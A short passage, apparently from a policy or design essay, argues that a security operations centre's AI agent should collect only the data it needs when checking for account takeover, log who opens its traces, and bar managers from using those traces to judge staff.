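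The objection is a reason to collect less in each search. To check for an account takeover, the agent may need to know that the mailbox forwarded 40 messages to an unfamiliar address, but not their contents. The SOC should also log who opens a trace and forbid managers from using traces to judge staff performance. That ban protects employees and helps keep the agent out of the AI Act's category for systems that evaluate staff.
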